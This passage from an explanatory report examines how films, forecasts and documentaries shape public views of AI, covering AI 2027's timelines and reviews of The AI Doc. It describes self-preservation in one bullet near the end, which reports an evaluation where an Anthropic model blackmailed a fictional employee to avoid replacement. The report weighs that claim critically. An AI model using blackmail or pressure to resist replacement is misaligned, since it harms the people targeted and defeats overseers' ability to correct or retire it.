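Bingaman and Tellesen were surprised by their result because they knew of five earlier studies that linked science-fiction viewing with support for emerging technologies. That link probably exists partly because people who like imagining new technology watch science fiction for that reason, even though the genre is full of disasters. A film can also make a technology look exciting and useful even when the plot is a warning. For example, many people would accept the risks in *Jurassic Park* for a chance to see a dinosaur.

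The type of technology also seems to matter. Fiction includes both loyal and murderous robots, and their effects may cancel out in a survey about AI in general. Autonomous weapons are portrayed much more negatively. Since cultivation requires a consistent message, this could explain why Carpenter and Young found more opposition among fans while Brewer and colleagues found no overall difference. However, this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and none of these studies measured how the films their respondents had watched portrayed weapons.

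*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research, similarly concludes that the effects of AI fiction on lay people are complex and depend heavily on context. That describes the literature fairly, but the findings would also look this way if the true effects were close to zero and different surveys picked up different chance results.

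### Why viewing habits are weak evidence of influence

The most obvious problem is self-selection. People choose what to watch, and someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films that match that view. A study that follows the same people over time can partly deal with this by measuring changes in their attitudes. But Brewer and colleagues' two surveys were only about six months apart, and cultivation is supposed to take years. If *The Terminator* had shaped someone's view of AI by the age of 20, their March answers would already reflect the effect, and a study of change between March and autumn would miss it.

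Researchers also rely on people's own accounts of what they watch. Few people can say accurately whether they watch science fiction "a few times a month" or "a few times a week", and much science fiction has nothing to do with AI. Someone who often watches stories about time travel and alien invasion counts as a heavy viewer, while someone who has seen *Ex Machina* five times and nothing else doesn't. Random errors like these usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. A real effect is therefore still possible despite the null results, although they make a large one less likely.

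A subtler difficulty is that almost everyone has had some exposure. Most Americans have seen at least one of the famous AI films, and people who have never seen *The Terminator* still know roughly what happens in it. If these stories have shaped a whole culture's idea of AI, heavy and light viewers could hold the same beliefs because of them, and comparing the two groups would miss the effect. Films could therefore matter even if surveys find no difference between the groups, but this kind of influence is very hard to test with a survey.

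People's trust in scientists and technology companies predicts their opinions of AI much better than their viewing does. In the Californian survey, people who were more willing to leave decisions about science to scientists gave more favourable answers on all eleven outcomes. In *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, a survey of 981 American adults, trust was a stronger predictor of opinions of AI than media use, knowledge or ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI.

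Some researchers suspect that people keep believing films are powerful because the belief is convenient. Pintér describes the work of Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and argued in 2010 that they use science fiction as an alibi. If the public fears a technology because of films, experts can dismiss the fear without answering it. Kitzinger's argument is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company or a researcher blames Hollywood for public concern about AI, though it doesn't show that films have no influence. Campaigners are tempted to believe that films change minds for a different reason, which is that it would justify paying for them.

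### Experiments with films, pictures and reminders

An experiment avoids self-selection by randomly assigning what each person sees. Carpenter and Young included two small experiments in their survey. The first tested whether people objected more to autonomous weapons when the weapons were called "killer robots". The second tested whether a reminder of science-fiction films changed people's answers, by asking half the sample about the films before the questions on weapons and the other half afterwards. Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect overall, though the reminder seemed to strengthen opposition among the heaviest viewers.

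These results count against the accusation that campaigners frighten the public just by saying "killer robots". They are weaker evidence about films. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* reminds them of the film, but if it changed their view of armed machines in 1984, that change would be there whether or not a pollster mentioned it. The result for heavy viewers also comes from a small part of a sample of 1,000, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

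Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by several of the same researchers, that combined pictures with arguments. Some participants read that AI was a source of social progress, and others that it was a danger that could get out of control. The pictures showed either menacing fictional AIs, such as Skynet, or friendly helper robots. Support for AI was highest among people who saw the hopeful text with a friendly robot, and lowest among those who saw the alarming text with a menacing AI. The pictures apparently had the most effect when they matched the text. If that holds outside the experiment, a still from *The Terminator* above a news story about extinction could make readers more hostile to AI than the story would by itself.

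Appel and colleagues tested the effect of fiction more directly by using a whole film. They assigned 56 people, mostly women, with an average age of 21, to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his humanlike service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who go to interview the inventor of a time machine. The researchers questioned everyone straight after the film and again two weeks later.

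People who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. Those with a clearer idea felt a stronger connection to such robots, and those who felt the connection were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there after two weeks, which is some evidence that a single film can have a lasting effect. However, the randomised experiment fully supports only the first step, that the film changed how clearly people understood robots. The later steps are correlations between people's answers, which a general liking for gadgets could also produce.

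The sample was also small, and the film was a gentle one about a robot that helps an old man. A frightening film would not necessarily have an equal and opposite effect. *The Terminator* might well give people a clearer idea of robots and a lower opinion of them, or they might dismiss it as entertainment.

### What *The Day After Tomorrow* did to its audience

Researchers have studied Roland Emmerich's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) far more closely than any of these. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days. Before its release, many environmental campaigners hoped it would help their cause, while many climate scientists feared that its exaggerations would make people dismiss global warming.

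Both groups were partly right. For *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities before and after the film, and telephoned 149 of them about four weeks later. After the film, viewers thought climate change was less likely than before, but they were more willing to act against it themselves and to demand action from politicians.

In cultivation theory's terms, viewers' factual estimates and attitudes moved in opposite directions. The film may have changed what they thought the question was about. They arrived picturing slow warming, but after watching a continent freeze in a few days, they may have judged the probability of something more like that. Their willingness to act could have come from the story's emotional force, which doesn't depend on thinking the plot is likely.

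A film about superintelligence could do the same. A viewer might leave thinking that a machine takeover is a Hollywood fantasy but still believe governments should monitor AI companies more closely. The film would then appear to have failed in a poll about the probability of catastrophe but succeeded in one about regulation.

Reusswig and colleagues questioned the same people twice, so the change can't be due to differences between people who chose the film and people who stayed at home. But they had no comparison group watching something else, and answering a questionnaire about climate change in the foyer may have led people to watch more attentively or to answer more dutifully afterwards. The follow-up calls reached only about one in eight of the original group.

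The American evidence looks more clearly positive. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, an article named after the film, Leiserowitz describes three national surveys, taken a week before the release, three weeks after it and four months later. Among viewers, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who hadn't seen the film. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. Howell notes that British studies also found increased concern. *Does tomorrow ever come?*, a survey of British filmgoers, belongs to the same group of studies.

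Leiserowitz takes this as proof that a film can have an impact "at scale". But part of the 11-point gap probably existed before anyone saw the film. Although he controlled for demographic and political differences, two Democrats of the same age can differ a lot in how much they care about the climate, and the one who cares more is more likely to see a film about it. A Big Think column on the film's impact describes the same pattern with *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *The Passion of the Christ*, which drew mostly people who already agreed with them and reinforced their viewers' beliefs.

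Even if the film caused the whole gap, its effect on the country would have been modest. About 10% of Americans saw it, so an 11-point rise among them would lift national concern by about one percentage point. That is still a couple of million adults, a large effect for one film but too small for most opinion polls to detect. Viewers also seem to have absorbed the film's errors along with its alarm. Of the beliefs it spread, Reusswig and colleagues rate a shutdown of the Atlantic current as contested but possible, and a new ice age caused by warming as very improbable or simply false.

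Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Because the rise began before the film opened, trailers, interviews and news coverage must have prompted the early visits, including some by people who never went to see it.

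## Why are AGI forecasts hard to explain to a general audience?

The public usually hears an AGI forecast as a single year, without the probabilities behind it. That year can move later even though the forecaster has learnt nothing new, and two forecasters who name the same year may mean different things by AGI. Films are also a difficulty because they take years to make, while forecasts now change within months. Admitting uncertainty is less of a problem than many communicators fear. In experiments, people trust a number nearly as much when it comes with a range, though vaguer admissions of doubt lower their trust.

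### A forecast with invented numbers

In this example, which uses fictional numbers, a forecaster writes down at the start of 2027 the chance of AGI arriving in each year. The last column shows the same forecast two years later, if AGI has not arrived and the forecaster has learnt nothing else.

| Year | Chance of arrival that year | Running total | Chance that year, as of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
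| 2027 | 8% | 8% | – |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% | – |
| 2029 | 11% | 31% | 13.75% |
| 2030 | 10% | 41% | 12.5% |
| 2031 | 9% | 50% | 11.25% |
| 2032 | 7% | 57% | 8.75% |
| 2033 | 6% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Later or never | 37% | 100% | 46.25% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, but the headline "AGI in 2028" would still have an 88% chance of being wrong. The median is 2031, the year by which the total probability reaches 50%. The headline "AGI in 2031" would have a 91% chance of being wrong, because the median only divides the probability in half. The largest entry, 37%, is for AGI arriving after 2033 or never, which a headline can't give as a single date.

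If 2027 and 2028 pass without AGI, the forecaster removes the 20% assigned to those years and divides the remaining chances by 0.8 so that they again add up to 100%. The new running total is 46.25% at the end of 2032 and 53.75% at the end of 2033, so the median has moved from 2031 to 2033. A journalist could truthfully report that the forecaster has pushed AGI back by two years, but anyone who found that reassuring would have misunderstood it, because the chance of AGI in the coming year has risen from 8% to almost 14%.

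Over a year or two, the median of a consistent forecast will move later just because time has passed without AGI arriving. Forecasters also learn something from uneventful years, and one whose median keeps moving later for decades should start to doubt the method.

### Why *AI 2027* told one dated story

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

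The team chose a dated story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and a concrete prediction lets people check years later who was right. Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a detailed one can be more useful even if it is unlikely.

When the team began drafting AI 2027 in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided this would take too long and change little. In a note added to the website in November 2025, they explained that they had still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

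When Alexander announced the project in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. The most likely year in a forecast can also be an unusually early one, which may seem odd. In the invented forecast, for example, 2028 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that AGI comes later or never.

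The team wrote the story one period at a time, which may also have made its timeline fast. A writer who picks the most likely next event at each step leaves out every unlikely delay, such as a war or a chip shortage, but in reality some unlikely delays occur.

### How the forecasts have moved since

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which maintains *AI 2027*. They use "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The medians in this table come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published in January 2026.

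| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2070 figure is a rough conversion of the 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo gave in 2018. Even allowing for that imprecision, his median moved by about four decades before *AI 2027* and by less than three years in the nine months after it. While the team was writing, his median shifted to a date one year later and Lifland's to a date seven years earlier, which narrowed the gap between them from eleven years to three.

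In 2026 the forecasts began moving earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

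METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a contribution by November 2026. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

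Some readers think this is an overreaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, an AI newsletter issue, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. That is a good objection to the range of 35% to 65%, but not to the forecast about AI researchers.

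The forecasts also come with a condition that summaries seldom mention. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments heeded the warning and slowed development, and AGI then arrived in 2038, the forecast would not have been wrong, but almost everyone would probably think it was.

### How the press reported the changes

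Around the start of 2026, when the medians were still moving later, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected to this article and to coverage in four other outlets, complaining that some of the articles implied it had been confident about 2027. Most of the articles also mistook the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's numbers, for Kokotajlo's view.

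The project also complained that journalists had compared the old mode with a new median. In the invented forecast, a journalist making that mistake would compare 2028 with 2033 and report a five-year delay. But the median has moved by two years, and the mode by one, from 2028 to 2029.

This is the project's own account of its coverage, but a much later article makes the same kind of error. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. According to the project's records, it had moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030, so the article reported a delay of less than three years as one of seven. The article was also out of date, because the project's forecasts had moved earlier in April and August. They moved much earlier again a month after the article.

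The *AI 2027* project is partly to blame for the confusion about its forecasts. It concedes that it did not prominently display its old medians or its new most likely years. Many people who see the title will also assume that the project predicts AGI in 2027, even if a note on the website says otherwise.

### The arrival of what?

Definitions of AGI differ between surveys, and a single team may forecast several milestones. Two articles about Kokotajlo could accurately give different dates, such as 2028 and 2030, if one is about automated coders and the other about AI that outperforms experts at everything. A reader who sees both might assume he has changed his mind or that a journalist has made a mistake. Another definition, on Astral Codex Ten, is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which a system could meet without being able to do physical work.

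Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by "timelines". They range from the development of a system with particular abilities, through the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to the death of every human. These events could be years apart, and some may never happen. A phrase like "doom timeline", which the Independent used in its headline about the project, could refer to almost any of them.

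AGI may also not arrive at a single moment. Mowshowitz accepts that AI systems won't start improving themselves at 8:52 on a particular Tuesday, though it can still be useful to talk about a point by which the process has clearly begun. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, are much more sceptical of scenarios like *AI 2027*, and one of their earlier essays is titled *AGI is not a milestone*. They also think it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. A member of the public who splits the difference may therefore end up with a date that neither side has reason to believe.

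AGI may have no clear arrival date, which is particularly awkward for film-makers. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware on a single day, which gives the audience a clear before and after. In reality, AI could take over one kind of work after another over several years while people argue about whether it counts as AGI.

### Growth that looks slow at first

People are bad at judging growth that builds on itself. Suppose an AI system scores 2% on a difficult exam and its score doubles every year. After two years it scores only 8%, and most people would call it hopeless, but three years later it scores 64%.

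Even people who study AI for a living misjudge benchmark scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to having done so in early 2025. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. People can easily equate it with a rise from 10% to 12% because both are two points.

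Exponential growth also makes dates very sensitive to small disagreements. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple model based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made them twice as fast, and that a speed-up of about 20 times would correspond to an automated coder. The model assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings.

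If each doubling takes five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, the automated coder arrives after about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. If each takes three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it arrives after about 15 months, in late 2027. A six-week disagreement about the doubling time therefore moves the arrival date by six months, even if the other two numbers stay the same, and a newspaper could easily present the two dates as a clash between an optimist and a pessimist.

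### Which way recent forecasts were wrong

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most errors were underestimates, contrary to the common complaint that AI predictions are hype. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

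| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
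| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were more bullish than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. The last row is the most striking, because the researchers gave their answers in December 2024 and the breakthrough came within two years, almost three decades earlier than they predicted. Todd had also given a similar breakthrough only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

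Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. *AI 2027* was too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and by August the project had raised this to between 70% and 90%. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

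Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts. In the survey it describes, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests. The one large miss was also an underestimate. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

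These results cover test scores and revenue over a year or two, so they don't show that AGI forecasts are too late by a similar amount. The American public's 2018 forecast was too early. But the results do make it harder to dismiss short timelines by saying that AI forecasters always exaggerate.

### "Nobody knows" as a reason for calm

Someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can't know that it is far off, but many people hear that experts disagree by decades and conclude that there is no need to do anything yet. The invented forecast is very uncertain, and it still includes a one-in-five chance of AGI within two years. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that, without knowing when one might happen.

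Uncertainty isn't a reason for panic either. How worried someone should be also depends on how dangerous they think AGI is and how long it would take to prepare. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it only works when there is plenty of time, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback for a later date. This advice is sensible but hard to turn into a slogan, and a campaigner who wants people to act will be tempted to give them one frightening year. If that year passes without incident, people will find the next warning easier to ignore.

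### Films take longer than forecasts last

The time it takes to make a film adds to the difficulty. Chris Weitz reworked *AfrAId* after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the film did not reach cinemas until 2024, when many people in the audience had already used a chatbot.

If a documentary-maker had interviewed Kokotajlo in January 2026 for a film due out that Christmas, he would probably have given a median of December 2030. By the time of the release, he and his colleagues were giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so the film's account of his opinion would have been out of date.

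Forecasts can change faster than people can publish them, even on a website. *AI 2027* took more than a year to produce, and Kokotajlo's median had already moved by the time it was published. The team could add a note to the website later, but a finished film, or the video version of the scenario, is harder to update. A screenwriter can avoid the problem by leaving out the date, as most makers of AI films do, but then the audience learns nothing about timing.

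### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Communicators often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text that included a number, such as how many people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the number, and others also saw a minimum and a maximum. A third group instead read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

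People's trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when it appeared alone, 4.31 when it came with a range, and 3.51 when it came with the vague statement. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the vague statement but not with the range. When the researchers combined all four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the numbers, but only about a quarter as much as vague statements did.

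In the later experiments, a central number with a range in brackets did not detectably reduce trust, but in one of them trust fell when people saw the range alone or a "±" figure. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because people didn't notice that it meant anything. Among 1,531 BBC website readers who answered questions about an article on unemployment, those shown a range trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the others did.

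All these numbers described the present or the past, and people may judge predictions differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,309 British adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, presented alone, with a range of 371 to 1,081, or with a vague statement of uncertainty. Others read a similar text about the previous week. The range had no significant effect on trust for either week, while the vague statement again reduced trust in the number.

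In a larger study in 12 countries, Kerr and colleagues found that a range slightly lowered trust in a hospital statistic, but not in the people who produced it. They also cite another team's experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Some people seem to react badly to any range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

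Admitting doubt in words can sometimes increase trust. In an experiment described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students read news articles about cancer research and rated the scientist as more trustworthy when the scientist personally pointed out the study's limitations. People may have responded better to this because explaining a specific weakness, such as a small sample, is more informative than saying that a number could be higher or lower.

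The evidence favours giving the public numbers. The invented forecaster could replace "AGI could come soon, but nobody really knows" with a one-in-five chance of AGI by the end of 2028, an even chance by the end of 2031, and a better than one-in-three chance that it arrives after 2033 or never. People also interpret words like "likely" quite differently, which is another reason to use numbers.

But none of these experiments used an AGI forecast, and they measured whether people trusted a number, not whether they understood it. van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. An unemployment figure also has a clear upper limit, while the range for AGI may have to run from next year to never.

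## How did The AI Doc present experts' disagreement to cinema audiences?

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 104-minute American documentary from 2026 in which the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts what AI will do to his child's world. It gives both people who expect catastrophe and people who expect abundance plenty of time to make their case. Viewers can easily see that the experts disagree, but they learn much less about why. Most critics liked the film, but few people saw it in cinemas, and nobody seems to have measured whether it changed what viewers believe.

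### Who made it and who appears

Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed *The AI Doc* (Focus Features, 2026). Roher won an Oscar for *Navalny*, a documentary about the Russian opposition leader. The producers of *The AI Doc* include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. The team spoke to about 140 people in preparation, and Roher then interviewed more than 40, according to the festival's own report on the premiere, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026).

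Tristan Harris, one of the film's interviewees, helped prompt its making. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the harms of technology. After ChatGPT appeared, he approached the producers to discuss generative AI. They watched his presentation *The AI Dilemma* and decided to make AI their next subject. This account comes from *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a hostile Techdirt review by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, which cites a podcast conversation between Harris and the producers.

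The interviews fall into roughly four groups.

| Group, in order | Some of the people | What they tell Roher |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish | AI far smarter than people could wipe them out without hating them |
| Optimists | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Reid Hoffman, Daniela Amodei | Technology has improved life before, and AI will improve it enormously |
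| Critics of present harms | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Karen Hao | AI companies are already harming people |
| Company heads | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The risks are real, and the answer is testing, government help and international coordination |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to take part. Tallerico (2026) notes in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* that Elon Musk of xAI agreed but never turned up.

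Mowshowitz's *Movie Review* describes the arguments most fully. He shares the pessimists' worries and admires the film. Ladish explains instrumental convergence in everyday terms: a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and people building a road don't hate the ants whose nest is in the way. As far as Mowshowitz can remember, nobody in the film uses the word "alignment". Roher is terrified by what he hears, and his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, says she needs him to find some hope. He then goes to the optimists, saying openly that he wants to feel better.

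Roher's journey is partly a product of editing. Decca Muldowney and Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, wrote *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026) soon after the premiere. They point out that Roher seems to meet new people after the optimists, but many of the clips come from interviews the audience has already seen. If he had put his footage of Bender first, the quarrel between pessimists and optimists might have looked like a side issue, because she thinks both are talking about imaginary technology.

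### What the expectant father does for the viewer

Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child today. Viewers who can't judge whether a neural network might resist shutdown can still understand someone who says they won't have children because of AI. The question also makes it harder for experts to stay abstract. Yudkowsky says he won't have a child in these circumstances, Dario Amodei says people should do whatever they would have done anyway, and nearly all the optimists say there has never been a better time. Altman's answer, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March", drew something between a laugh and a gasp at Sundance.

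These answers are a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, though. Two people could both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and make opposite decisions about having children, because one thinks a short life is worth having and the other can't bear the thought of it. Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously but sides with the optimists about children, because he thinks they are far better off with whatever time they get than never having existed. Altman's calm may reflect his own outlook more than OpenAI's safety work.

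The device also lets Roher admit that he doesn't understand the technology. He is swayed by whoever is in front of him, which Mowshowitz considers a strength because the film is open about it. But an audience absorbed in Roher's story will probably follow his reactions, and he believes almost everyone. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* finds more anxiety than technological rigour at the heart of the film.

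### What it tells viewers about timing and probability

Harris makes the most memorable statement about timing when he says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Tallerico takes this to mean within the next decade. Americans usually start high school at about 14, so the line implies a catastrophe by about 2040 for a child born in 2026, or by about 2030 for a child who is ten in 2026. Harris is also reporting the views of an unknown number of people second-hand, and he does not indicate how confident they are.

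Other statements in the film are also vivid but imprecise. Yudkowsky talks of the "abrupt extermination" of humanity, and another interviewee warns of "the last mistake humans will ever get to make". According to *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026), the pessimists often reply with some version of "maybe" or "probably" when Roher asks whether an apocalypse is coming. A more hopeful expert suggests that everyone could have an AI chip in their brain by the 2030s.

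None of the lines that reviewers quote contains a percentage or a range of years. Yet the film interviews Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, who has been publishing his median forecasts for years. Pulliam-Moore remembers him as a whistleblower who talks about how AI companies shape their products. The film explains other difficult ideas with playful animation, and it could have spent a few seconds showing the wide range of dates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. Viewers would then have known that "their kids won't see high school" is one view among many, and that a fair number of researchers thought AI could advance that fast.

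### Why the experts disagree

Mowshowitz says the optimists' case is almost entirely that technology was good before and so will be good again. One optimist says the real question is whether humanity can survive without AGI, and mentions asteroid strikes. The writer Aella left the film angry that the optimists had offered no arguments. Mowshowitz wasn't angry, because he thinks the lack of arguments shows the audience that the optimists have no good reason for being unworried.

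The economist Robin Hanson objected that there are better arguments for thinking extinction unlikely, even if nobody in the film made them. Field's survey of AI experts found several in common use, including the objection that people could switch a dangerous AI off. There are replies to these arguments, but viewers can't weigh a reply to an objection they haven't heard. An audience that hears only that people have always feared new technology may conclude that sceptics have nothing else to say.

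The two camps also agree on more than the film's structure suggests. Harris and other pessimists accept that AI could bring huge benefits. They disagree with the optimists mainly about whether people could stay in control of a system powerful enough to deliver those benefits. Non-specialists can follow that question, and it would have given them something to listen for in both sets of interviews.

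Bender disagrees with both camps because she doubts that the technology they describe will ever exist. Muldowney and Bender complain that the film lumps together the various products now sold as AI and confuses them with future machines. They call the result hype "of the doomer-booster variety". Pulliam-Moore likewise says that frightening predictions are among the main ways AI firms advertise, and prefers the part of the film that explains language models as pattern-recognition systems trained on huge amounts of data.

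The belief that AI products are immensely powerful can be true even though AI companies benefit from it. Todd's review of recent forecasts found that most people had expected too little progress. Several of the pessimists, including Yudkowsky, also want to stop the companies from building these systems, so they are unlikely to be trying to advertise them. Bender's challenge still deserved a better place in the film. The film puts it after the optimists and alongside deepfakes and water use, which makes it look like more worries for the list rather than a reason to question what all the earlier speakers said.

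### Is it false balance?

Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc* of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A television debate between a climate scientist and someone who denies that the climate is warming is a familiar example. She objects that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction.

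The comparison with climate change doesn't fit well, because Field's survey found that scepticism and concern about catastrophic risks were both common among experts, so neither is a fringe position. Choosing Yudkowsky to represent the worried side is selective, since the film also interviews Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who shares much of the worry. Mowshowitz thinks the optimists are the ones without arguments, and Bender thinks neither camp deserved the platform. Each of them has to decide who is right before saying which side got too much time.

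Viewers of The AI Doc can't tell from the film how common each position is. It presents Yudkowsky and Verdon, who are near opposite extremes, as representatives of two camps, although many researchers fall between them. Quoting a survey would have helped more than adding or removing a speaker.

Weiss-Blatt is also right that the film should have said more about its speakers. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Leahy has proposed a 20-year pause in AI development. The film places Harris between the camps, but his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. The same standard should apply to optimists such as Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who talks in the film about the benefits of a technology her company sells.

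Three factual claims, Weiss-Blatt argues, needed checking:

- **Blackmail.** Ladish tells Roher that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under strong pressure before it did so. Both points can be true, because nobody has to teach a model to blackmail in order to build a test that makes blackmail likely. But the test is easy to lose from view. Silverstein came away writing that an AI had blackmailed a CEO because it "feared" replacement, when the victim was a fictional employee.
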